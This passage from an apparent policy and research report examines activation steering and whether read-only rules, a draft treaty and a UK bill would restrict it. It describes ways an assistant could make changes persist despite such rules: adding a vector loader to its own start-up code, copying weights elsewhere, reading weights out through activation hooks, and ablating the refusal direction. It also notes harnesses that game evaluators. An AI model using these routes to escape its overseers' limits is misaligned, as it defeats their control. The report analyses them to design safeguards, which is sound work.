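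The method worked much less well when the improved model had not come from reinforcement learning, and some of these runs collapsed. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' result for distilled models. Cai and colleagues also found that fixed vectors did poorly near the end of the network, where few later layers remain to make the same vector affect different inputs differently. Varying the vector's strength with the activation solved much of this problem.

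Different sets of steering vectors can improve the same model. Cai and colleagues tested a small model on science questions, and it scored 67.5% with their best set of vectors. They then trained seven more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the model still scored 62.0% with the last. A list of forbidden vectors would therefore be easy to get around.

Image generators show the same pattern. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six image models that other researchers had improved by reinforcement learning. They trained vectors to make the original models imitate the improved ones, using the same vectors for every prompt. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement. When they ran reinforcement learning on the vectors themselves in one image model, the gains were 104.6% of those from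 changing the weights for drawing requested text correctly, and 103.6% for matching human preferences.

### Computing a vector and training one

A steering vector has the same form whatever method produced it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and note that finding the direction for a concept can take anything from simple arithmetic to "a large training run".

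Meral and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same models. They averaged the difference between the improved model's activations and the original's, and used the result as a steering vector. This recovered 21.5% of the gain in drawing text, while the trained vectors recovered 94.4%. On a test of placing the right objects in a picture, averaging recovered 12.2% and the trained vectors 95.9%. Averaging did better for human preferences, recovering 61% to 79%. In the text-drawing model, the trained vectors kept 96% of their gain after the researchers removed the part that pointed along the average, so the average had mostly missed the useful direction.

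Training a vector uses the same procedure as training a weight. The toy model from the first section computes a = 2x₁ − x₂ and outputs 3a, so it gives 21 for the input (4, 1). Suppose the right answer is 27. We add a steering number s to a, starting at zero, and define the loss as half the squared error:

L = ½(3(a + s) − 27)²

The slope of L with respect to s is 3 × (21 − 27) = −18. With a step size of 0.1, the update sets s to 0 + 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, and the output becomes 3 × 8.8 = 26.4. If we instead train a new bias b in the formula for a, the slope is again −18, and b also becomes 1.8. The 2, −1 and 3 stay the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the program stores 1.8 as a parameter or as a steering vector.

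A trained vector is small, but finding one can take a lot of computing. Cai and colleagues used 8 or 32 chips per run, and Meral and colleagues needed up to 17 hours on one high-end chip for each image model. Panickssery and colleagues used averaging instead, which took only minutes. If a rule banned training, blocking gradient calculations would stop the usual methods, although someone could in principle improve a short vector by trial and error using only forward passes.

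### Limits of steering

Many uses of steering offer no advantage over a good prompt. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests, among other things, whether a method can get a model to include a chosen concept in its answers. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations such as *AxBench* showed that simple prompting often beat the existing steering methods, which also worked poorly on new concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes part of the benchmark's conclusions and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

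Jin and colleagues describe their method, FLAS, as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on the benchmark. FLAS trains a network that takes the current activations and the requested concept as input, then moves the activations in several steps, differently for each token. This is closer to attaching a second model than to adding a fixed vector.

Wehner and colleagues are more positive about steering. Their comparison of published results suggests that methods that change a model's internal representations tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. Papers that introduce a new method often report results on tasks that suit it, which may explain some of the disagreement. Results also depend on the task. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse when the model had to imitate a public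 figure, which requires knowledge. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering always beat asking the model to reason step by step on the logic problems in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

An averaged vector can work overall but fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that vectors shifted between 29% and 43% of test examples in the wrong direction. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), traced this mainly to pairs of prompts whose differences point in different directions. If one pair gives (0.7, −0.8) and another gives (−0.5, 1.0), the average is (0.1, 0.1), which hardly resembles either. Steering for better reasoning can also make correct answers wrong. *Identifying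 and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) addresses this by training a classifier to predict failures from early activations and steering only when the classifier predicts one.

Strong steering can severely damage a model's performance. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and four at strength 5. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering a Llama model with eight billion weights towards an "educational" manner lowered its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. The damage depends on the concept as well as the strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when it steered towards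 honesty but did little harm when it steered towards compassion.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that strong steering made Qwen2.5-7B's text lose coherence but barely changed the model's MMLU score. MMLU asks a model to choose one of four answers, which is much easier than writing a sensible page. An inspector therefore has to use longer tasks to tell whether a steered model has lost or gained ability.

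These failures mostly involve vectors that researchers computed or picked from a set of patterns, then scaled by hand. Reinforcement learning tests the vector on whole answers and adjusts it whenever it does badly, so it tends to avoid directions and strengths that ruin the text. The failures are a reason to doubt that a quick experiment will accidentally make a model smarter, but they are weak evidence about how much someone could improve a model on purpose.

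### Eliciting an ability or adding one

Sinii and colleagues found that trained steering vectors did almost as well as full fine-tuning, and concluded that steering only elicits, or brings out, abilities that the model gained in its original training. This conclusion relies on a working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. Their experiment shows that small vectors are enough for large gains, but it does not test that assumption. Someone who wants to exempt steering from a ban on improving AI could argue from the same conclusion.

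Other evidence does support the argument. Vectors imitated distilled models less well than models trained by reinforcement learning, which would not be expected if a vector could add any ability. Meral and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to teach image models to draw six fictional people the models had never seen. Vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the likeness that an ordinary adapter gave, and adapters with the same number of parameters as the vectors did better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds evidence from outside steering. Fine-tuned maths models initially beat their base models by about 27% on average, but the gap almost vanished after a short round of reinforcement learning to make every model familiar with the test.

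But the line between bringing out an ability and creating one is less clear than the argument suggests. Suppose a neuron outputs x − 10 when this is positive and zero otherwise. If x is always between 0 and 5, the neuron always outputs zero. Adding a constant 8 to its input makes it output x − 2 whenever x is above 2, so its output now varies with x. The weights are unchanged and the same vector is added for every input, yet the model computes something it never computed before. Whether the ability was already there depends on whether we count everything the weights could compute after a suitable change to the activations.

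Meral and colleagues collected 146 image requests that one model had failed three times in a row. On a fourth attempt, the model succeeded on 14.9% of them without steering and on more than three quarters with steering. The model could in principle already draw these pictures, but a user would hardly ever have seen one.

For a rule against improving AI, what people can do with an ability matters more than where it came from. If steering lets a model design an experiment that it otherwise couldn't, the experiment is just as useful as if the ability had come from training. The steered model could also help build a successor whose weights contain abilities that no vector could have brought out. A rule that permitted unlimited elicitation would let an assistant get most of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model without changing any weights.

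It is unknown how much steering would improve the strongest models. The language models that gained ability in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, and the tests covered maths, science questions, code and following instructions, but not AI research. The largest gains were in base models. Companies have already trained the strongest models heavily with reinforcement learning, which probably leaves less ability for a steering vector to bring out. The small gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is some evidence for this.

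Elicitation also has a limit that ordinary training lacks. Each new vector acts on the same fixed weights, so repeated rounds should bring smaller and smaller improvements, while a developer can keep training weights on new data. Nobody can currently calculate this limit from the weights. Evaluators can only search for better vectors and record the best score so far, so a failed search does not prove that the model has reached it.

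## How an intervention made while the model runs can leave a lasting change

A hook changes a model only while it is attached, but the experiment can leave behind a vector, a set of answers, a calculated weight matrix or new code. Someone can use any of these to make the change last, and a read-only rule would need a different safeguard for each.

### Saved vectors and permanent hooks

The simplest way to make steering last is to save the vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights of Llama-3-8B. A limit on file size could stop an assistant from saving a new model but would not stop it from saving a vector. An assistant that could not write files could still print the numbers in its report. A trained vector has no short recipe, but someone else can recompute a vector that came from averaging if they have the prompts, layer and strength,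 which fit in a sentence for the "Love" and "Hate" vector.

Software can then reapply the vector on every run. TransformerLens lets a researcher mark a hook as permanent, so that the command that clears ordinary hooks leaves it in place. The start-up code must still attach the hook again each time the program restarts. llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, has an option to load a file of steering vectors at start-up and add them on every forward pass.

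In May 2024, Anthropic offered the public a steered model called Golden Gate Claude for a day. Its researchers had found a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they held it at a high level while the model answered. The model then brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. Anthropic had not fine-tuned the model to do this, and could have kept the steering on indefinitely.

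A hash of the weight file cannot detect any of this. A rule would have to cover the start-up code and every file it loads to block this route. An inspector could hash those files together with the weights and restart the program before checking it, since restarting would clear any hook that the start-up code does not attach.

### Writing the intervention into the weights

Someone with write access can add a constant steering vector to a bias term, or remove a direction from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Every copy of the edited weight file then includes the change. Developers often train a model further after releasing it, which might undo the edit.

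Glass and colleagues tested this on five models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. In one experiment they removed or weakened the refusal direction, so that the models stopped declining harmful requests. In the other they strengthened a direction for brief answers. They then trained each edited model further in one of two ways. Some models learned from examples of good answers for 1,024 steps, and others went through about 420 steps of reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring their answers. The averages across the five models were:

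| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To measure how much of an edit's effect survived further training, Glass and colleagues divided the change that remained by the original change. Llama-3-8B refused 98% of harmful requests before the edit, 4% after it and 45% after training on examples, so the surviving share was (98 − 45) / (98 − 4) = 0.56. Averaged over the five models, training on examples undid 69% of the effect on refusals, and reinforcement learning undid 2%. The results varied a lot between models, and in SOLAR-10.7B training on examples completely undid both effects.

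The content of the training data probably explains much of the difference between the two edits. About one in a thousand example answers was a refusal, which pushed the models back towards refusing, while few examples encouraged long answers. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table does not show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better in general.

Even where the old behaviour came back, the edit stayed in the weights, and further training reversed at most 0.79% of it in any run. In the earlier example of directional ablation, the part of the matrix that wrote along r was (3, 1.2), and the edit reduced it to (0, 0). Undoing the edit would mean adding back a multiple of (3, 1.2). Training could instead add (−0.12, 0.3), which is at right angles to the old pattern. The layer would then write along r again, but in response to different inputs. The updates that Glass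 and colleagues measured were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.071 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). The models must have recovered the old behaviour mainly in some other way, which the experiments did not trace.

An inspector who finds the edit in the weights therefore cannot tell whether it still works. Developers also cannot rely on further training to remove an unwanted edit. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behaviour after any training. Blocking write access to the weights, both in storage and in memory, prevents an assistant from making such an edit, unless a person installs the matrices it has calculated.

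### Training on a steered model's answers

Distillation can preserve the effects of an intervention even when no weight edit is equivalent to it. An assistant attaches a hook to one copy of a model, the teacher, and saves the teacher's answers to a set of questions. Someone then trains another copy, the student, on those answers without the hook. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the saved answers more likely, so the student learns some of the behavior the hook caused. The assistant never changes a weight and saves only text.

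Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, made the effect of a steering vector last by training on the steered model's outputs. The vector discourages a reasoning model from stopping to check its work. A hook adds it only at paragraph breaks, so no weight edit is equivalent. Vitenko ran Qwen3-8B with the hook on 6,268 maths problems, kept the shortest correct solution to each, and trained a LoRA adapter on these solutions to produce a student model. With no hook, the student used 33.2% fewer tokens than the original model on 1,000 new problems, and its accuracy was 0.85 percentage points lower. A student trained on the unsteered model's shortest correct solutions used only 0.2% fewer tokens, so the shorter style came from the steering. On harder problems, the steered model's student used 28.7% fewer tokens and lost 1.44 points of accuracy. Vitenko trained each student only once.

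The student can learn more from each answer if the teacher also supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. The training program then reduces the difference between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

loss = Σ p ln(p/q)

Suppose there are two possible tokens. The steered teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

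Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, used this loss to turn a steering vector into a lasting gain in ability. A model attempted 512 maths problems four times each. To get the steering vector, they averaged the activations from attempts that reached the right answer within a set length and subtracted the average from all the other attempts. They then used the vector to steer a frozen copy of the model. The student generated its own solutions, and the steered copy supplied the target probabilities at each token. This process needs a way to check the final answers, but no worked solutions from people or a stronger model.

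For a DeepSeek reasoning model with eight billion weights, average accuracy on four maths competitions rose from 67.6% to 71.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate programming experiment, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 65.7% to 70.9%, but its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 49.6% to 51.0%. That experiment took about 79 GPU-hours, not counting the search for the best layer and strength, compared with 101 for reinforcement learning. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector with a random one or reversed it, the student got worse as training went on.

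A student can also improve when steering does little for the model itself. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the worked solution to each problem, then steered it to stop it citing the solution and make it reconsider uncertain steps. Steering Qwen3-4B directly left its accuracy on three maths competitions almost unchanged. The student trained with the steered teacher scored 61.1%, compared with 59.4% for the original model and 52.5% for a student whose teacher had the solutions but no steering. For the other two models, the student's score was within a point of the original model's. Some of the improvement may have come from the worked solutions. But evaluators who test only a steered model could underestimate what someone could gain by training on its output.

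Filtering the saved answers may not remove the effect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher receives the instruction "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to cats, then train the student, a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than the original model does.

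Blank and colleagues found that the instruction works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the instruction and steered the teacher with the vector, the preference still passed to the student. Students trained on the output of a model steered with a random vector learned that vector too, though it did not give them a recognisable trait. In the 2026 paper *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the researchers trained the teacher's vector on 50 example answers about a favourite animal, with the weights frozen, then made the steering as strong as they could without spoiling the number sequences.

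Traits rarely pass between unrelated models, probably because a vector helps predict text from the model it came from much more than text from a different model. Blank and colleagues found the trait only in students trained with LoRA, not after full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also notes that Cloud and others saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models.

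A ban on saving text would make research impossible, so a rule would have to control how people use the text afterwards. An assistant could label every answer from a steered or ablated model, and developers could keep labelled answers out of training data unless a person approves them. The label would have to stay with the text even when the text looks like a harmless list of numbers.

### Steering or ablating during training

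A hook can also shape the weights during training. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, such as a habit of flattering users, made by the usual averaging. Adding one during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards can stop the weights from learning an unwanted trait, even though the vector pushes the model towards that trait.

For example, the toy model outputs 3a, which is 21 for the input (4, 1). Suppose the training data contains an unwanted answer of 27 for this input. Ordinary training would raise a bias b on the activation from 0 to 2, because 3 × (7 + 2) = 27. If a hook adds 2 to the activation during training, the output is already 27. The error is zero, so b stays at 0, and removing the hook brings the output back to 21. If the hook adds 3 instead, the output is 30, and training lowers b to −0.9 with a step size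 of 0.1. Without the hook, the model then outputs 18.3, which is further from the unwanted answer than before training.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in an "evil" persona. A judge model scored the finished models from 0 to 100 for evil behaviour. On the most extreme data, the score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 when a hook had added the persona vector during training. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the trait in place. As in the toy model, the persona vector reversed the push that training gave the activations along the trait direction. It could also reduce a trait the model already had. But adding the vector still partly worked when Grant and colleagues removed the component of the training signal along the trait direction, so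 the toy model explains only part of the effect.

The hook also affected things it was not meant to change. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, to see whether it could learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals without the vector, but only 50.8% with it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked at a more serious side effect. They fine-tuned three models on answers containing made-up facts while adding a vector for that trait, then attacked the models to elicit harmful answers. Against Qwen2.5-7B, 72.3% of the attacks succeeded without the vector and 4.4% at the highest steering strength. The trait itself fell much less, from close to 100% to 77.3%. With a vector for flattery, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B became slightly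 more successful, rising from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so they didn't reveal these changes. Each result comes from a single run. Fine-tuning on made-up facts had itself made the models easier to attack, so much of the improvement may have come from preventing that damage.

Ablation can play a similar role. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, a hook removes the directions for unwanted concepts during every forward pass of training. If g is the training signal at that layer, meaning the change in activations that would reduce the error, the signal that passes back through the hook is:

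g′ = g − r(rᵀg)

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 2), rᵀg is 2.2 and g′ is (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r. The earlier layers therefore get no direct push to write along r, and the model has to learn the task in some other way. When the researcher removes the hook after training, the weight changes made while it was in place remain. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise describes the persona-vector method as acting only during training and being absent when people use the model.

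A ban on training stops an assistant from using either method on its own. But if a person does the training, the assistant's whole contribution may be an 8-kilobyte vector, and the finished model will contain no hooks for an inspection to find. So the training record would have to list every active hook as well as the data.

### Copying the model

A user with read-only access to a file can usually still save a copy of it. An assistant with read-only access to a model's weights could copy them to another computer and edit or fine-tune the copy without changing the original file or its hash. To prevent this, the system has to control where the assistant can send data as well as which files it can change.

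Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outside evaluators deeper access to a model can make tampering, reverse engineering and theft of the weights easier. They add that even the probabilities a model gives to its next token can reveal its size and details of its design. As a safeguard, they suggest letting evaluators work through an interface that runs the model without giving them the weights.

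An interface that lets users insert and record activations, the same operations that activation patching uses, can still reveal the weights. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by the matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 0]]. If a hook replaces the input with (1, 0), the output is (1, 3), which is the first column of W. If it inserts (0, 1), the output is (2, 0), the second column. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, a researcher could insert an input with a single 1 in a different place at each of 4,096 text positions and read off the whole matrix in one forward pass. If the layer has a bias, inserting zeros reveals it.

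A hook that only reads activations can do this too, though less directly. Suppose ordinary text produces the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0), with outputs (3, 3) and (2, 6). Halving the second output gives the first column of the weight matrix, (1, 3), and subtracting that column from (3, 3) gives the second, (2, 0). In a real model, rounding errors would make the recovered weights less accurate, and the text would have to produce enough different inputs.

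Limiting hooks to the residual stream would make it much harder to copy the weight matrices, because the stream shows only the combined effect of a layer's matrices and nonlinear steps. But it would also prevent researchers from patching or ablating single heads and neurons. Limiting how much data can leave the server interferes less with research, because copying all the matrices takes about as much data as the weight file, while a steering vector or a table of results takes very little. The limit should not apply to data that stays on the server, since recording the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at 32 layers for a 1,000-token text produces about 260 megabytes.

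### Tools and memory around a frozen model

An assistant can also make itself more capable without changing any model's weights or activations. An AI agent consists of a model and the software that runs it. This software stores the agent's instructions, gives it tools and decides when it has finished. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call this software the agent harness in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* and argue that an agent's success depends as much on the harness as on the weights.

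*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) let an agent rewrite its own code while the underlying models stayed frozen. The agent started with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent read the records of its failed tests, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested the new version on programming tasks and kept it in the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best version had better tools for viewing and editing files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

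The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system had developed its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with that model. The improvement was in the code, so it carried over to a model that had not been used to develop it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later system could also rewrite its own training program and update the model, but they did not try this.

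Researchers have since extended the idea to newer models. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model with fixed weights proposed changes to its own harness, and the system accepted only those that did not lower its test scores. The success rate rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the harness that changes from round to round includes the agent's entire source code, with its instructions and tools. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed, and warns that a self-modifying harness could learn to satisfy the evaluator without doing the task.

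This route can also make steering permanent. An assistant that can attach hooks to the model it runs on could save a useful vector and add a line to its own start-up code that loads the vector. Every later session would then begin with the steered model.

To block the route completely, a rule would have to stop the assistant from writing any code or notes it could reuse, which would rule out most research. A narrower rule could let it write freely within a project but run that work on a copy of the harness. The system would restore the original harness when the project ended, and a person would review any tool, note or vector before it carried over to the next project. The reviewer could check an archive like the one Zhang and colleagues kept, which records every version of the agent and what changed.

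## Where draft treaties, laws and research access schemes put the line

Nobody seems to have written a law, treaty or access policy with activation hooks in mind, but several texts distinguish changing a model from using it, and they draw the line in different places. Three experiments from earlier sections show the differences: steering a model with either the "Love" minus "Hate" vector or a vector trained by reinforcement learning; ablating the refusal direction; and patching activations from the sentence about Mary into its altered version.

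### A draft treaty that counts training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and research into better methods. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not exist.

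The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to hand over the code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights and biases.

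A trained steering vector fits this wording well. It specifies how information moves through the network, because the program adds it at the same layer on every pass, and adding it at every token position gives the same result as a new bias. A developer could argue that a vector in a separate file belongs to the software around the model, but the definition describes what a parameter does and doesn't mention storage. The draft also defines AI as a "computational system", which could include the code that adds the vector.

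An averaged vector is harder to classify. Subtracting one set of activations from another does not optimise anything, but researchers usually try several layers and strengths and keep the best, as Panickssery and colleagues did with 50 held-out questions. If the vector counts as a parameter, this small search could make the experiment a training run.

Article II also defines "methods used to create frontier models". This definition covers architectures, training algorithms, data curation and post-training, but it leaves out methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting. Whether it leaves out steering depends on how a reader understands "parameters":

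| Experiment | What it optimises | Changes stored weights or biases? | Changes any fixed numbers that direct the forward pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged steering vector, added with a hook | Layer and strength | No | Yes |
| Averaged steering vector, written into a bias | Layer and strength | Yes | Yes |
| Trained steering vector, added with a hook | The whole vector | No | Yes |
| Refusal direction, removed with a hook | At most, which direction to remove | No | Yes |
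| Refusal direction, removed from the matrices | At most, which direction to remove | Yes | Yes |
| Patching from one sentence into another | Nothing | No | No |

On the narrow reading, the exclusion covers every experiment that uses a hook, while on the broad reading it covers only patching, whose inserted values come from a particular run. Oddly, on the broad reading, ablating the refusal direction from all 65 matrices of Llama-3-8B may not count as a training run, because it involves little or no optimisation even though it is a large change to the parameters.

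In practice, the training limits would allow all of these experiments because of their size. The most expensive vectors that Meral and colleagues trained took 17 hours on one high-end chip. If the chip was as fast as an Nvidia H100, which the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, and ran at full speed, it performed 989 trillion operations a second:

989 × 10¹² × 17 × 3,600 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹

This is about 1/165 of the reporting threshold and 1/1,650 of the limit on further training. Article IV applies its limits to each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a laboratory could train many vectors without reporting any of them.

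Scher and colleagues included the limit on further training because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them have downloadable weights. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications. This assumes that large modifications take a lot of computing. The steering results weaken that assumption, although fully fine-tuning the small models in those experiments would probably have stayed under the limit too.

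The draft's methods of checking what chips are doing would also miss small training runs. One proposal would limit the speed of connections between chips, because training large models requires chips to exchange far more data than running them does. Training a vector on one chip needs no connections between chips. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations.

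### Research limits and exceptions in the treaty

Article VIII restricts research, however little computing it uses. It covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing needed. An ordinary steering, ablation or patching experiment does neither. A study that found a way to get the benefits of reinforcement learning with much less computing might do both, even if each run were tiny. Scher and colleagues warn of this kind of advance, saying that a major innovation in the use of fine-tuning or inference would threaten the agreement, possibly with little notice.

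The version of Article VIII on the site If Anyone Builds It is broader. It restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. If this version also leaves out methods that do not change parameters, it would treat two forms of the same discovery differently. Vitenko's vector makes a reasoning model recheck its work less often, and it could fall outside the restriction when attached with a hook. Vitenko also trained an adapter on the steered model's answers. That changed parameters and made the model a third cheaper to use, so the restriction could cover it.

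The commentary in the 2025 paper, however, suggests that the restriction could cover steering, since it includes advances in the algorithms used in inference, and steering is one of these. Scher and colleagues would leave such disputes to a Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban.

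The draft's exceptions apply to its training limits. Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It could allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ operations, or presume approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. In the paper, either the United States or China could veto an exception, whereas Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It* requires a two-thirds vote of the council that governs the treaty. A laboratory might not need an exception to write a backdoor repair into a model's weights, because the repair can use so little computing.

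There is no exception for AI assistants that do safety research, whether or not they can write to weights. Scher and colleagues reject the idea that automated research could make a long halt unnecessary, calling it "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Early systems may also be misaligned, and people would then have to get useful work out of them despite that.

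They also accept that the draft, which concentrates on preventing training, would need controls on inference if AI could automate much of AI development. This gap matters for a read-only rule. Checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, Anthropic's automated work had closed most of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so this part of the draft needs revising.

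### A British bill that counts human approvals

The United Kingdom's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill instead draws the line according to who directs the research. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew up the bill and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's motion on 8 September, under a procedure that gives a member a short slot to propose a bill.

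Such bills rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back this one, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI published a draft before the bill reached Parliament, and the version Sobel introduced may differ in detail.

Section 6 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would have the government list automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant", meaning a goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. This covers enabling AI systems to do a substantial amount of AI research with "material autonomy". The research can include choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, and training, testing or optimising AI systems "or their components", so it need not involve changing weights.

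An AI system acts with material autonomy if it meets both of these conditions:

- It determines or materially influences the research's objectives, agenda, designs or methods.
- No person has specified or approved them before each material stage of direction or design.

Under this definition, a person who chooses a steering vector, a layer and a set of prompts, then tells an assistant to run the experiment, is not automating research in the prohibited sense. The same would be true if the person approved a plan to fine-tune the model. But an agent that chose its own patching experiments would act with material autonomy, even if it had read-only access to the weights.

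The draft does not define "stage", so it is unclear how many plans a person would have to approve. The interpretability agent that Haklay and colleagues tested carried out roughly 450 component analyses and chose its own experiments for each. A person would have to approve six plans if each of the six tasks in the study were a stage, or about 450 if each component were.

The draft does not require the approval to involve much thought. Elsewhere, ControlAI disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when defining what an AI system can do independently. Section 6 lacks this wording, so someone who approved every plan within seconds could argue that the agent was not autonomous, although a court might disagree. The rule would work better if it included the stricter wording.

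Under section 14, anyone who intentionally engages in automated AI research commits an offence. An individual could face up to life imprisonment, and a company a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions would not help much. The draft treats automated AI research as one way of facilitating superintelligence. Intentionally facilitating superintelligence is a separate offence, for which the draft rules out the defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was an adjunct to other research. A laboratory running autonomous safety research would have no exemption, even if it followed a strict read-only rule.

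Other parts of the draft concern what a model can do, whoever does the research. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology. The precautions include making sure that training, fine-tuning, reinforcement "or other optimisation processes" do not reward these skills. Training a steering vector is an optimisation process, so a developer could not avoid the duty by leaving the weights alone. An averaged vector that made a model better at hacking might fall outside this precaution, but it could still count as a material improvement, which the draft defines as one that a relevant expert would see as a meaningful increase in the skill.

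Weights appear by name only in the section on penalties. After a conviction, a court would have to confiscate everything relevant to the offence, including "model weights, parameters, and trained or partially trained models", and normally order its destruction. The list also covers software, research records and copies, and it applies to items used in testing as well as training. It would almost certainly cover a saved steering vector, whatever the vector was called.

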